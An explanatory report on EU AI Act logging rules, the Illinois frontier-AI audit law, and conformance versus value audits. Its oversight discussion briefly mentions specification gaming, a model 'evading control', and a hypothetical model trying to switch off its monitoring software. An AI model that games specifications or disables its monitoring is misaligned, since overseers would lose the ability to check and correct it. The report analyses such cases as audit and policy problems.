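# Legal requirements for AI decision logs and periodic audits, and how audits can test whether an AI system's rules still reflect public values

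## What logging and audit rules are meant to check

A log is a record of events that a computer system produces automatically while it runs. An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria, and it ends in a report. The European Union has passed a law requiring logs in "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and Illinois has passed one requiring outside audits of the largest AI developers.

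Logs and audits let outsiders check an AI system's constraints, which are the limits on what it may do. A developer can impose constraints through training, written rules, or software that blocks some of the system's outputs. A system's specification is the document that states its constraints and intended behaviour. Outsiders might want to know whether the system follows its specification. They might also want to know whether the specification itself is still right, which even perfect compliance would not show.

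### Four links from a value to a record

A value is a belief about what is good or desirable, such as safety or privacy. Somebody turns the value into a written constraint, the AI system follows that constraint more or less closely, and software records part of what the system does.

In an invented example, a health service offers its patients a chatbot. The value its managers want to uphold is protecting patients from wrong doses of medicine. They write a constraint that the bot must refuse to state drug doses and must refer the user to a clinician. The behaviour is the bot's reply when a father asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old. The record, which software stores, contains the question, the reply, the time and a label for whether the bot refused.

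*Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates three levels that correspond roughly to the start of this chain: the task a designer wants the system to perform, the proxy objective the designer specifies so the system can learn the task, and what the system actually does. For example, predicting the next word of a text has proved a powerful but imperfect proxy for giving a sensible response. Those three levels may be enough for a designer who can watch the system at work, but an auditor who arrives months later also needs the record.

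Any of the four links can fail while the other three hold. Suppose the father says he is writing a school quiz, and the bot gives him a figure in millilitres. The bot's behaviour has failed, but the rule was clear and the log contains the whole exchange, so engineers can find and fix the fault.

The log may omit the breach. If the service stores only the conversations that its safety filter flags, the log will leave out any reply the filter missed. An auditor who relies on that log will find no breaches, and so can't tell this bot from one that never commits any.

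Bad drafting is harder to spot because the bot follows the rule as written. A rule against stating doses does not stop the bot from telling a parent that it is fine to double the amount on the packet. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at the AI company DeepMind, use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare it to a student who gets the right answers by copying someone else's homework. They were describing systems that learn by pursuing a reward, but a bot can also follow a loosely worded rule without achieving the rule's purpose.

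The remaining failure can happen without any change to the system. The rule is well drafted, the bot follows it and the log is complete, but over some years the public comes to think that the rule withholds too much, since patients can read the dose on the leaflet anyway and a clinician may take two days to call back. The log might contain hints of this, such as users who ask three times and then give up, but an auditor cannot tell from it whether the public thinks the rule is wrong or a few users were merely annoyed.

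It is hard to say how often such gaps occur in working systems. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics, reports a significant gap between the values designers intend, the values a design embodies and the values people realise when they use it. In one of its cases, explanations of an AI system's outputs can lead people to believe, without justification, that the system deserves trust. Because the review covers academic articles, it is decent evidence that the gaps exist but weak evidence of how common they are.

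### Conformance audits and value audits

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. It distinguishes an audit from auditability, which refers to the features of a system that make an audit possible. A good log is one of those features. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) also includes a predefined baseline in its definition, and it sorts AI audits by baseline. Technical audits measure properties such as accuracy, legal audits assess compliance with regulation, and ethical audits apply voluntary principles.

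A conformance audit checks whether the system or its developer follows the written rules. The specification already provides the baseline. The audit tests the behaviour link, and because auditors often learn about behaviour from logs, a careful audit also tests the record link. For the chatbot, an auditor could send several hundred questions about doses, count the refusals, and check that every exchange appears in the log.

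A value audit tests the value and constraint links by checking whether the written rules still express the values behind them. The auditor must first establish a baseline by reconstructing what the health service wanted the rule to achieve and finding out what patients, clinicians and the wider public now want from it.

Engineers call a similar distinction verification and validation. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, apply it to values. Verification ensures that the implementation correctly incorporates human values, and validation ensures that the resulting decisions align with human values or societal principles. The parallel is not exact, because a conformance audit compares the system with a text, whatever values that text contains. Tzeng and Dignum also list what "correct" alignment would look like as an open problem. In their example,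 a factory pollutes a region but brings it jobs, and one person defends the factory for the good of the community while another opposes it for the same reason.

The dose rule has the same problem. Care for patients is a reason both to refuse to state a dose and to state one to a parent who will otherwise guess. An auditor therefore cannot deduce the right rule from the value alone and has to look at how people judge particular cases.

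Current proposals for auditing AI companies lean towards checking whether companies do what they say and follow existing rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information verify the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable systems. These auditors would also measure each company against its own stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They could define their own metrics, and the risks they examine would include social harms such as addiction to AI. But the three standards don't include what the public thinks of the policies, so a company could presumably pass with a rule that most people reject.

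Much of what researchers call AI auditing falls short of either kind. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing how AI components fit together in larger systems, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor would be, and more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that the audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits, and evaluations are expected to provide less assurance. Its evidence comes from the research literature, so commercial certification may be better.

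### Why a sound constraint can stop fitting

A constraint that was right when the health service wrote it can become wrong if the model, its use, or public values change.

The language model behind the chatbot may change, for example when the supplier replaces it. The new model may interpret the word "dose" more narrowly, so that the same sentence in the specification permits more. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to models, the surrounding software and users' behaviour can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Matters that change slowly, such as a company's governance, would be assessed in depth periodically. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and automated monitoring would cover whatever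 changes from day to day.

The chatbot's use changes when different people bring it different questions. If nurses in care homes start using it to check prescriptions, its instruction to refer users to a clinician sends one clinician to another. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) points out that the context can even change between one decision and the next, as when a robot moves from one person's room to another's and has to switch its behaviour.

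Much of the literature on how values themselves change comes from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel at Delft University of Technology. In value-sensitive design, engineers identify the values at stake in a technology and build them in from the start. Van de Poel (2018) observed in *Design for value change* that practitioners of this approach had paid little attention to how values may change while people adopt and use a system, and proposed a taxonomy of such changes. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), a commentary that van de Poel co-wrote, describes five kinds of change with examples. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented dose rule.

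| Kind of change | Example from Van Der Weij and colleagues | Possible counterpart for the dose rule |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability, in energy technology | Patients' control over their own treatment, which the service had never considered |
| A known value becomes relevant to the technology | Mental health, after people living near wind turbines suffered from the noise | Equal access, after it emerges that some patients have no clinician to turn to |
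| Priorities shift | Car designers give more weight to pedestrians and cyclists | Access to information comes to outrank protection from error |
| The meaning of a value shifts | Privacy comes to mean control of data more than a room of one's own | "Safety" comes to include harm from doses that patients had to guess |
| The detailed requirements shift | The EU outlaws battery cages, though animal welfare may matter no more than before | A regulator decides that reading out the packet leaflet is acceptable |

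AI has already prompted at least one such change. *Understanding technology-induced value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) gives the example of explainability, which people articulated as a value in response to the opacity of machine learning. A specification written before that shift could hardly have provided for explainability.

How often a value audit should be repeated depends on how fast values change, and researchers disagree about that. *Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) contrasts several positions. Geert Hofstede held that cultural values typically take 50 to 100 years to change, barring extreme events. Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values mostly before adulthood, so societies change as generations replace one another. Other studies have found faster shifts after terrorist attacks, the financial crisis and the Covid pandemic. If Hofstede is right, a yearly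 survey of the public's basic values would pick up mainly noise. But a regulator can change the detailed requirements in a day, and new evidence can make a known value relevant almost as quickly, so auditing values only at fixed intervals seems inadequate.

Finding out what people value does not settle what a rule ought to say. Van de Poel treats the two as relatively independent, since one can explain exactly why a society's values shifted and still judge the shift to be a mistake. A survey in which most patients want the chatbot to state doses would therefore be a reason to reopen the rule, but dropping it would require a further argument. Van de Poel also suggests thinking of value change as a change in justified beliefs about what is valuable, so new evidence can make a design unacceptable later even though it rested on the best knowledge of its day. If a study showed that patients whom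 the bot turns away often guess the dose and come to harm, the case for the rule would weaken even before public opinion changed.

Even describing the public's values can be difficult. Van de Poel draws on Cristina Bicchieri's account of "pluralistic ignorance", in which everyone in a group follows a norm because they believe the others approve of it, while most of them privately do not. Bicchieri's example is female genital cutting in countries such as Sudan and Burkina Faso, where surveys show low support for a widespread practice. An auditor who asks patients what they want and what they think most patients want may get two different answers, and someone has to decide which one counts as the public's values.

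Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend that designers monitor values throughout a product's life and redesign it where necessary. They also recommend designs that are easy to adapt, or that remain good enough under several sets of values. A dose limit in an editable rule fits this advice better than one the developer has trained into the model, because the service can revise the rule without retraining the model.

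### Financial audits, flight recorders and the ethical black box

The idea of the outside audit comes largely from finance, where independent accountants examine a company's confidential books and publish an opinion that investors can rely on. Brundage and colleagues cite this as proof that companies can share sensitive information under controlled terms. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises accounting firms in the United States. The analogy fits conformance audits better than value audits, because a financial auditor works from accounting standards and isn't expected to ask whether the public still agrees with them.

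The idea of automatic logging comes from flight data recorders, or "black boxes", which arrived in larger aircraft in 1958 and now record more than 1,000 parameters. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry an equivalent to continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need it to discover why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without such transparency.

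Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. Each record has a date and time. The device is meant to capture the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them, but the draft makes the field for a decision and its reason optional, so a recorder could meet the standard without recording any decisions. Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest ones. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, note that an aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. That may be enough after a crash, which everyone notices at once, but it would be useless for a wrong dose that comes to light through a complaint three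 weeks later.

It is harder to decide what the recorder should store for software than for aircraft. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes storing the internal states of the robot's "ethical governor", the part that does its ethical reasoning, so that an investigator can see exactly why the robot decided wrongly. A chatbot built on a language model may have no such separate part to record. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) extends the black box to AI systems in general, and notes that its designers must first identify which ethical measures to collect. For the health service, that choice determines what a later auditor can find. If the designers record only the occasions when the system states a dose, the log will contain nothing about the patient who needed to know a dose, was refused an answer and guessed.

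## What laws require AI systems to record

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to produce logs, but it lets developers decide most of what the logs contain. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants and a supermarket chain uses it to fill vacancies, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

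A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I lists product-safety laws, which cover AI systems that help keep products such as medical devices safe. The health service's chatbot might fall under neither annex. *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (Help Net Security, 2026), an article for software developers, lists deciding who gets healthcare benefits and triaging emergency calls among the high-risk uses. The chatbot does neither, since it answers questions about doses. The logging rules would probably apply to it only if it counted as a medical device.

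### Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)

The main rule, published on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, which Help Net Security takes to mean from deployment to decommissioning. The logs must cover events that help identify when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the deployer monitor it in operation.

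For the hiring program, relevant events could include a change of language model, a sudden rise in rejections, or a recruiter overriding a ranking. The provider has to draw up its own list.

Only remote biometric identification, such as matching the faces of passers-by against a police watchlist, has a list of minimum log contents. The system must be able to record the start and end of each use, the database it searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Input data that led to no match need not be logged, which protects the privacy of other passers-by. But if a camera films a wanted man and the software fails to recognise him, the log need not contain his face either, so an auditor could use it to study false matches but not missed ones.

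Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can change that period. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers. Financial institutions, including banks, keep their logs with the records that financial-services law already requires.

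### Start dates and exemptions

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the delay was meant to leave time for technical standards and other support. The regulation didn't amend Articles 12, 19 or 26, which set out the duties.

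The delay also enlarges a group of systems that may never have to keep logs under the Act. The duties apply to a system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly. A supermarket that begins using a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without keeping logs, while a rival would need them for a program launched in late December. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age.

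Article 12 also doesn't apply directly to some products in Annex I, namely cars, aircraft, trains and, since the amendment, machinery. The EU relies on separate laws for those products. For medical devices and the other products in the annex, the Commission can limit providers' logging duties where the product's own law protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify which systems and duties this affects by 2 August 2027.

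### Standards still in draft

A provider can most easily show that it complies by following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the European Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that anyone who follows it meets the matching part of the law. The Commission cited the first such standard for the AI Act in late 2026, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported, but it covers quality management, and there is still no harmonised standard for logging.

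Two forthcoming documents cover logging in AI systems. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it and connects it to the Act. National bodies voted on the international standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European document had gone out for comment. The German standards body's project page, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN), now dates the international standard 2026 but still labels the European version of that standard a final draft.

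The catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), prEN 18229-1, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. That would leave providers about six months before the first duties apply. Any delay would shorten a period that the EU created largely so that standards could be ready.

The European draft settles some matters that the Act leaves vague. Providers would choose what to log by analysing hazardous situations, meaning circumstances that expose people to possible harm, including interference with fundamental rights. They would have to keep reassessing that choice. The draft also counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. In the chatbot example, the clinician's failure to call the patient who was refused an answer could therefore be an event.

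However, the draft's definition of traceability favours conformance audits. Article 12 defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough of the system's operation to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A provider could meet that definition with logs that contain no evidence about whether the purpose, or the rules written to serve it, still suit the people affected.

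The international standard has a similar bias, at least in the draft that VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises. Systems would log events during routine operation, automated checks and human intervention, but most of the details they would record concern errors, such as error codes, severity, retries and recovery steps. The chatbot's correct refusal to state a dose is not an error, so a provider that followed the list closely could leave such refusals out of the log.

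The public has few ways to influence these choices. Standards organisations write the documents, and anyone who wants the complete European draft has to buy it. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the organisations develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

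### What the text leaves open

The Act doesn't prescribe a format or a set of fields. One provider of hiring software might store every CV, score and ranking, while another stores only the software version, the time and the final shortlist. Until a standard or a court narrows the options, both could claim to comply, and an auditor would struggle to compare their logs. The international draft won't fix this, because it includes a sample data structure but doesn't impose one.

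Part of the record may also be held by a company that is neither provider nor deployer. A hiring program might send each CV to another firm's language model and receive a score. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on how to build such a program lawfully. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they conclude that the program's provider is responsible for compliance but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The provider can log what it sent and what came back, but it may not know that the model has changed. Article 25, as amended in 2026, requires the two companies to agree in writing on the necessary information and access. Whether the developer must give notice of every change to the model will depend on the contract.

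Article 12 also doesn't mention protecting logs against later alteration. A writer for Help Net Security argues that a log is worthless as evidence if somebody could silently edit it. He is developing a tool for signing log entries, so he has an interest in the problem, and his claim seems too strong, because an investigator can still compare a provider's log with backups, emails or the deployer's own copy. But the Act's text does leave a gap. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's requirements down into practical checks. One check is for tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later change, but it comes from a professional auditors' manual rather than from the Act. The European draft standard has a clause on protecting logs, and engineers already know several ways to do it.

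The human part of a decision is harder to record. Suppose the hiring program ranks an applicant fortieth and a recruiter rejects her. An ordinary log would contain her CV, her score and the time, but not whether the recruiter read the CV or simply rejected everyone below twentieth place, so either case would look like a human decision.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that logs of this kind are insufficient for Article 12 when people and AI systems reach high-risk decisions together. It proposes also recording when authority passes between the software and a person, whether the software's actual role matches its declared one, when someone exercised oversight, how people corrected mistakes, and who was responsible for the final decision. An auditor could then see whether recruiters were letting a program sold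 as an advisory tool make the decision.

The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about wrong information from an airline's chatbot. These examples show how such a gap could arise, but not how often one hides a bad decision. The legal claim is also disputable, because Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and requires logs to identify the people involved only for biometric identification. Still, the paper seems right about the practical point, because most high-risk uses combine software with human judgement, and an auditor who sees only the software's part will tend to blame or clear the wrong party. A separate draft standard, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers human oversight and was open for public comment until 7 October 2026.

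### Six months of logs and a twelve-month audit

A company that keeps logs for only six months can't give an auditor a full year of evidence. Suppose the provider of the hiring program deletes each entry after six months, and auditors arrive on 1 January to examine the previous calendar year. The entries from January to June will be gone. If the auditors arrive on 1 March, they will find only the entries from September to December, a third of the year.

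For the log to cover the whole period, the company must keep each entry for at least the length of the period plus the delay before the auditors copy it, which is fourteen months in the second case. Otherwise, the log would no longer show a fault that appeared in February and disappeared in May, even though the company had broken no retention rule.

Six months is the minimum, and the phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" could justify a longer period. Where the possible harm is irreversible, the European draft would require the provider to keep logs until the harm can come to light and investigators can attribute it. An applicant might count as irreversibly harmed if the job she lost has since gone to someone else, but providers could dispute that. Article 19 doesn't mention audits, so a provider that wants to delete its logs early has a reasonable argument.

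The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, can order a company to retain data for systems the Office supervises directly, such as those in which one company makes both the general-purpose model and the product built on it. Such an order can't recover data the company has already deleted. A simpler fix is for auditors to copy a random sample of log entries every quarter. This would give them evidence from the whole year without anyone having to store every entry, though the sample could miss rare failures.

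Value audits need records that go back even further, since values can take years to change. An auditor might want to know whether patients in 2031 repeat a refused question more often than patients did in 2028. The health service could keep monthly counts of refusals and repeated questions after deleting the conversations, but those counts would cover only what somebody thought to measure before the deletion. If the service hadn't also counted the reasons patients gave for asking, a later auditor could see that frustration had grown but not why.

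### Older rules for credit and trading

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so a lender can't pick a plausible reason from a standard form if its software relied on something else. The federal consumer-finance regulator explained how this applies to AI in a 2023 circular, but withdrew the circular in May 2025. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) points out that the requirement is in Regulation B itself and that amendments in 2026 left it unchanged.

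Section 1002.12 of Regulation B requires lenders to keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons. For consumer credit, lenders must keep these records for 25 months after they notify the applicant, which is more than enough time for an annual audit.

High-frequency trading is a closer match for automated decision-making because software places the orders too quickly for a person to follow. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade this way to record each order immediately after submitting it, in a format the regulation specifies field by field, and to keep the record for five years.

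| Rule | Who keeps the record | What they keep | Minimum period | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs under its control | Automatic logs, with no set format | Six months, unless other law differs | Authorities on request; the two articles give no access to the people affected |
| US Regulation B | Lender | Application, information used and reasons for refusal | 25 months for consumer credit | Applicants receive the reasons; regulators can examine the file |
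| EU high-frequency trading rules | Trading firm | Every order, in a set format | Five years | Financial regulators on request |

The trading rules specify every field, but orders are unusually easy to describe. Each has a price, a quantity and a time, and few contain anything private. A conversation between a patient and a chatbot has no such obvious fields. Regulation B may be the better model for AI because it specifies what the record must be able to prove and lets the lender decide how. It also lets the person affected learn the reasons for a decision without reading a log. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a similar right to an explanation from the deployer, but Article 12 doesn't require logs detailed enough to support one.

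Guda and colleagues describe how hard that can be with current software. They used a group of AI agents, which are programs that plan and act with little supervision, to check the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system logged the tools its agents used, but an internal audit found that nobody could match those logs to applicants' cases. Without extra work, none of the agent software they used produced a record that could support the reasons for a refusal. Their remedy was to attach a case number to every step, including messages between agents, so that an auditor could reconstruct a decision from the number alone.

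The agents in the same project were also looking up a policy that the company had since replaced, so they kept demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. The agents were following their instructions, so checking for compliance would not have revealed the mistake. A log that recorded which version of the policy applied to each case would have. This is the team's own account, and nobody outside seems to have checked it, but both failures are plausible. Article 12 doesn't expressly require logs to record the case number or the policy version, the details that would have revealed these failures.

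### Personal data in logs

The most serious objection to keeping more detailed logs for longer is that they contain personal data. A hiring log holds people's employment histories, and perhaps the illness that explains a gap in one of them. A medical chatbot's log holds questions that patients might not ask a relative. Each extra month of storage exposes more of this data to thieves, curious employees and future owners of the company.

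The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and Article 19 allows data-protection law to override the six-month minimum for keeping logs. A provider therefore has to record enough to comply with the AI Act without keeping more personal data than the GDPR allows. That balance could change. Arthur Cox reported in December 2026 that EU governments had agreed a position on simplifying the data-protection rules.

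The proposal to log human decisions would also put employees at risk. A record of how long each recruiter spent on each CV would help an auditor tell real oversight from rubber-stamping. But a manager could use the same record to discipline slow staff, and recruiters who knew they were being timed might leave CVs open to make their reviews look longer.

One response is redaction, which removes identifying details before storage. Under the international draft, systems would record user identities only where privacy permits. Guda and colleagues' system extracted the required fields from each applicant's documents and reduced the personal details before passing anything to the model, so fewer of those details could end up in the model's logs. Redaction works well for names and addresses but less well for free text, because a patient who mentions a rare disease and a small town has practically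 identified herself. It can also remove information that auditors need, since they can't check whether a hiring program disadvantages disabled applicants if the log no longer shows which applicants are disabled.

Tiered access leaves sensitive details in the record but restricts who can read them. The international draft calls for rules on who may read, write or delete logs. It would allow outsiders access only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and eventual deletion. For the hiring program, the supermarket's managers might see weekly totals, an auditor might see individual decisions under code names, and only a named official could link a code to a person. This protects people from casual snooping, but only if the company enforces its own rules.

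Fixed deletion dates limit the damage if those rules fail. They are hard to reconcile with the European draft's requirement to keep logs until an irreversible harm can come to light, because nobody knows that date in advance. A company could set different dates for different layers, deleting conversations after fourteen months and coded decisions after several years, and keeping totals indefinitely. With such a scheme, privacy is a strong objection to storing every conversation for years but a fairly weak one to storing the software version, the rule that applied and the outcome.

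The EU combined several of these safeguards in Article 4a, which it added to the Act in 2026. In exceptional cases, providers may use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must use protections such as pseudonyms, document who has access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. They must also keep the data from all other parties. Read literally, this condition would exclude an outside auditor, who might have to ask the provider to run the test for bias against disabled applicants and rely on the result it reports.

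## What laws require periodic audits to examine

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the developer obeys the law's transparency rules and follows its own published safety plan, but won't have to ask whether the public would agree with that plan.

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois modelled much of the Act on laws in California and New York, but Latham & Watkins (2026) found no equivalent audit duty in either state's laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from transparency to verification, since earlier laws mostly make developers describe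 how they manage risk, while the Illinois law requires someone else to check.

The duty applies to any "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had, with its affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The supplier of the model behind the health service's chatbot might qualify, but the health service itself would not.

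### Section 10(d), clause by clause

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Other parts of the Act, including the whistleblower rules, start a year earlier (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The company must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act doesn't set a deadline for finishing the audit or define the period it must cover. The duty to publish a safety plan starts on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor would have little to examine in January 2028. The first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

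The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other. The company may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result. These rules exclude an auditor who owns shares in the company or earns a bonus for a clean report. Some conflict of interest remains, because the company still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. The Act doesn't name any standards, and which ones apply is much less clear for AI safety than for company accounts.

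The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. However, the company may make the auditor read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material. Some limits make sense, since details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But without copies, an auditor can't easily rerun an analysis later or let a colleague check it.

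The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the company has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given responsible senior staff enough authority
- a list of the people involved in the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
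- the methods of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The description of methods may be the most useful item to outsiders, because it would show whether the auditor tested any models or only read documents. The Act doesn't expressly require testing.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

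If the two authorities ask for the report, Section 10 entitles them only to a redacted version, so the officials who enforce the law may see no more than any visitor to the website. But the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

The company must keep an unredacted copy of the auditor's report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". That is far longer than the EU's six-month minimum for logs, but the report contains the auditor's conclusions and not necessarily the evidence behind them.

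### A plan that the company writes for itself

The auditor checks whether a large frontier developer has complied with all of Section 10. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document about how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must also review the framework every year, publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and avoid misleading statements about any of this.

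The Act lists the subjects a developer must address but leaves most of the details to the developer. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards only for a model that can guide a beginner through every step of making a nerve agent. Even if most people would want those safeguards once a model could help with half the steps, the developer would still pass the audit if it kept its promise, because this is a conformance audit. A value audit would have to start by testing whether the threshold reflects what the public wants.

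The company can also change the threshold, for example if it decides the old one was too strict, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The auditor can check that the justification appeared on time but has no duty to judge its quality, though publication lets others do so.

The requirement to describe how the framework incorporates national and international standards could bring in outside views, because the standards may reflect some wider agreement about acceptable risk. But a company could comply by describing a very limited use of those standards.

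There is a reasonable case for restricting the audit in this way, because auditors are good at checking evidence but nobody elected them to decide how much risk society should accept. An audit firm that failed a company because it disliked the company's threshold would be making public policy under a private contract. However, the Act doesn't give anyone else the job of judging thresholds. The state agency can recommend changes to the Act in a yearly report from 2029, but it cannot approve or reject a framework.

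The audit also leaves out most harms that ordinary users are likely to encounter. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. This definition would probably exclude a chatbot that gave wrong dosage information to a thousand parents in separate conversations, as well as a hiring program that rejected disabled applicants.

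Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, co-wrote a paper that similarly criticizes the industry's own proposals. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the paper notes that these proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

Even some of the Act's duties fall outside Section 10. Section 15 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An auditor who learned of a concealed incident might mention it under internal controls, but wouldn't have to look for one. Oddly, Section 17 lets a company follow a federal law instead of the Illinois Act only if the federal law requires audits of incident reporting, which the Illinois Act doesn't clearly require.

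### An audit without logs

The Act requires companies to keep documents, such as the audit report and the unredacted versions of what they publish, but it doesn't require AI systems to record events automatically. An auditor who wants to know how a model behaved therefore depends on any other records the company chose to keep.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that staff will review every attempt by a model to switch off its monitoring software. Without a log of those attempts, the auditor could confirm that a review procedure exists but not that staff had reviewed every attempt. The auditor would check for a log if the framework promised one, but a company that doesn't want its models' behaviour examined has a reason to leave that promise out. The EU's logging rules have the opposite gap, because they require records but don't provide for an outside auditor to read them.

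### Self-review in the EU

EU law relies more on companies to review themselves. Under Article 72 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data about the system's performance throughout its life, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. Because this "post-market monitoring" is continuous, the provider of a hiring program should be able to notice a sudden rise in rejections without waiting for a yearly audit. But the provider has to evaluate only whether the program complies with the Act, not whether applicants consider it fair.

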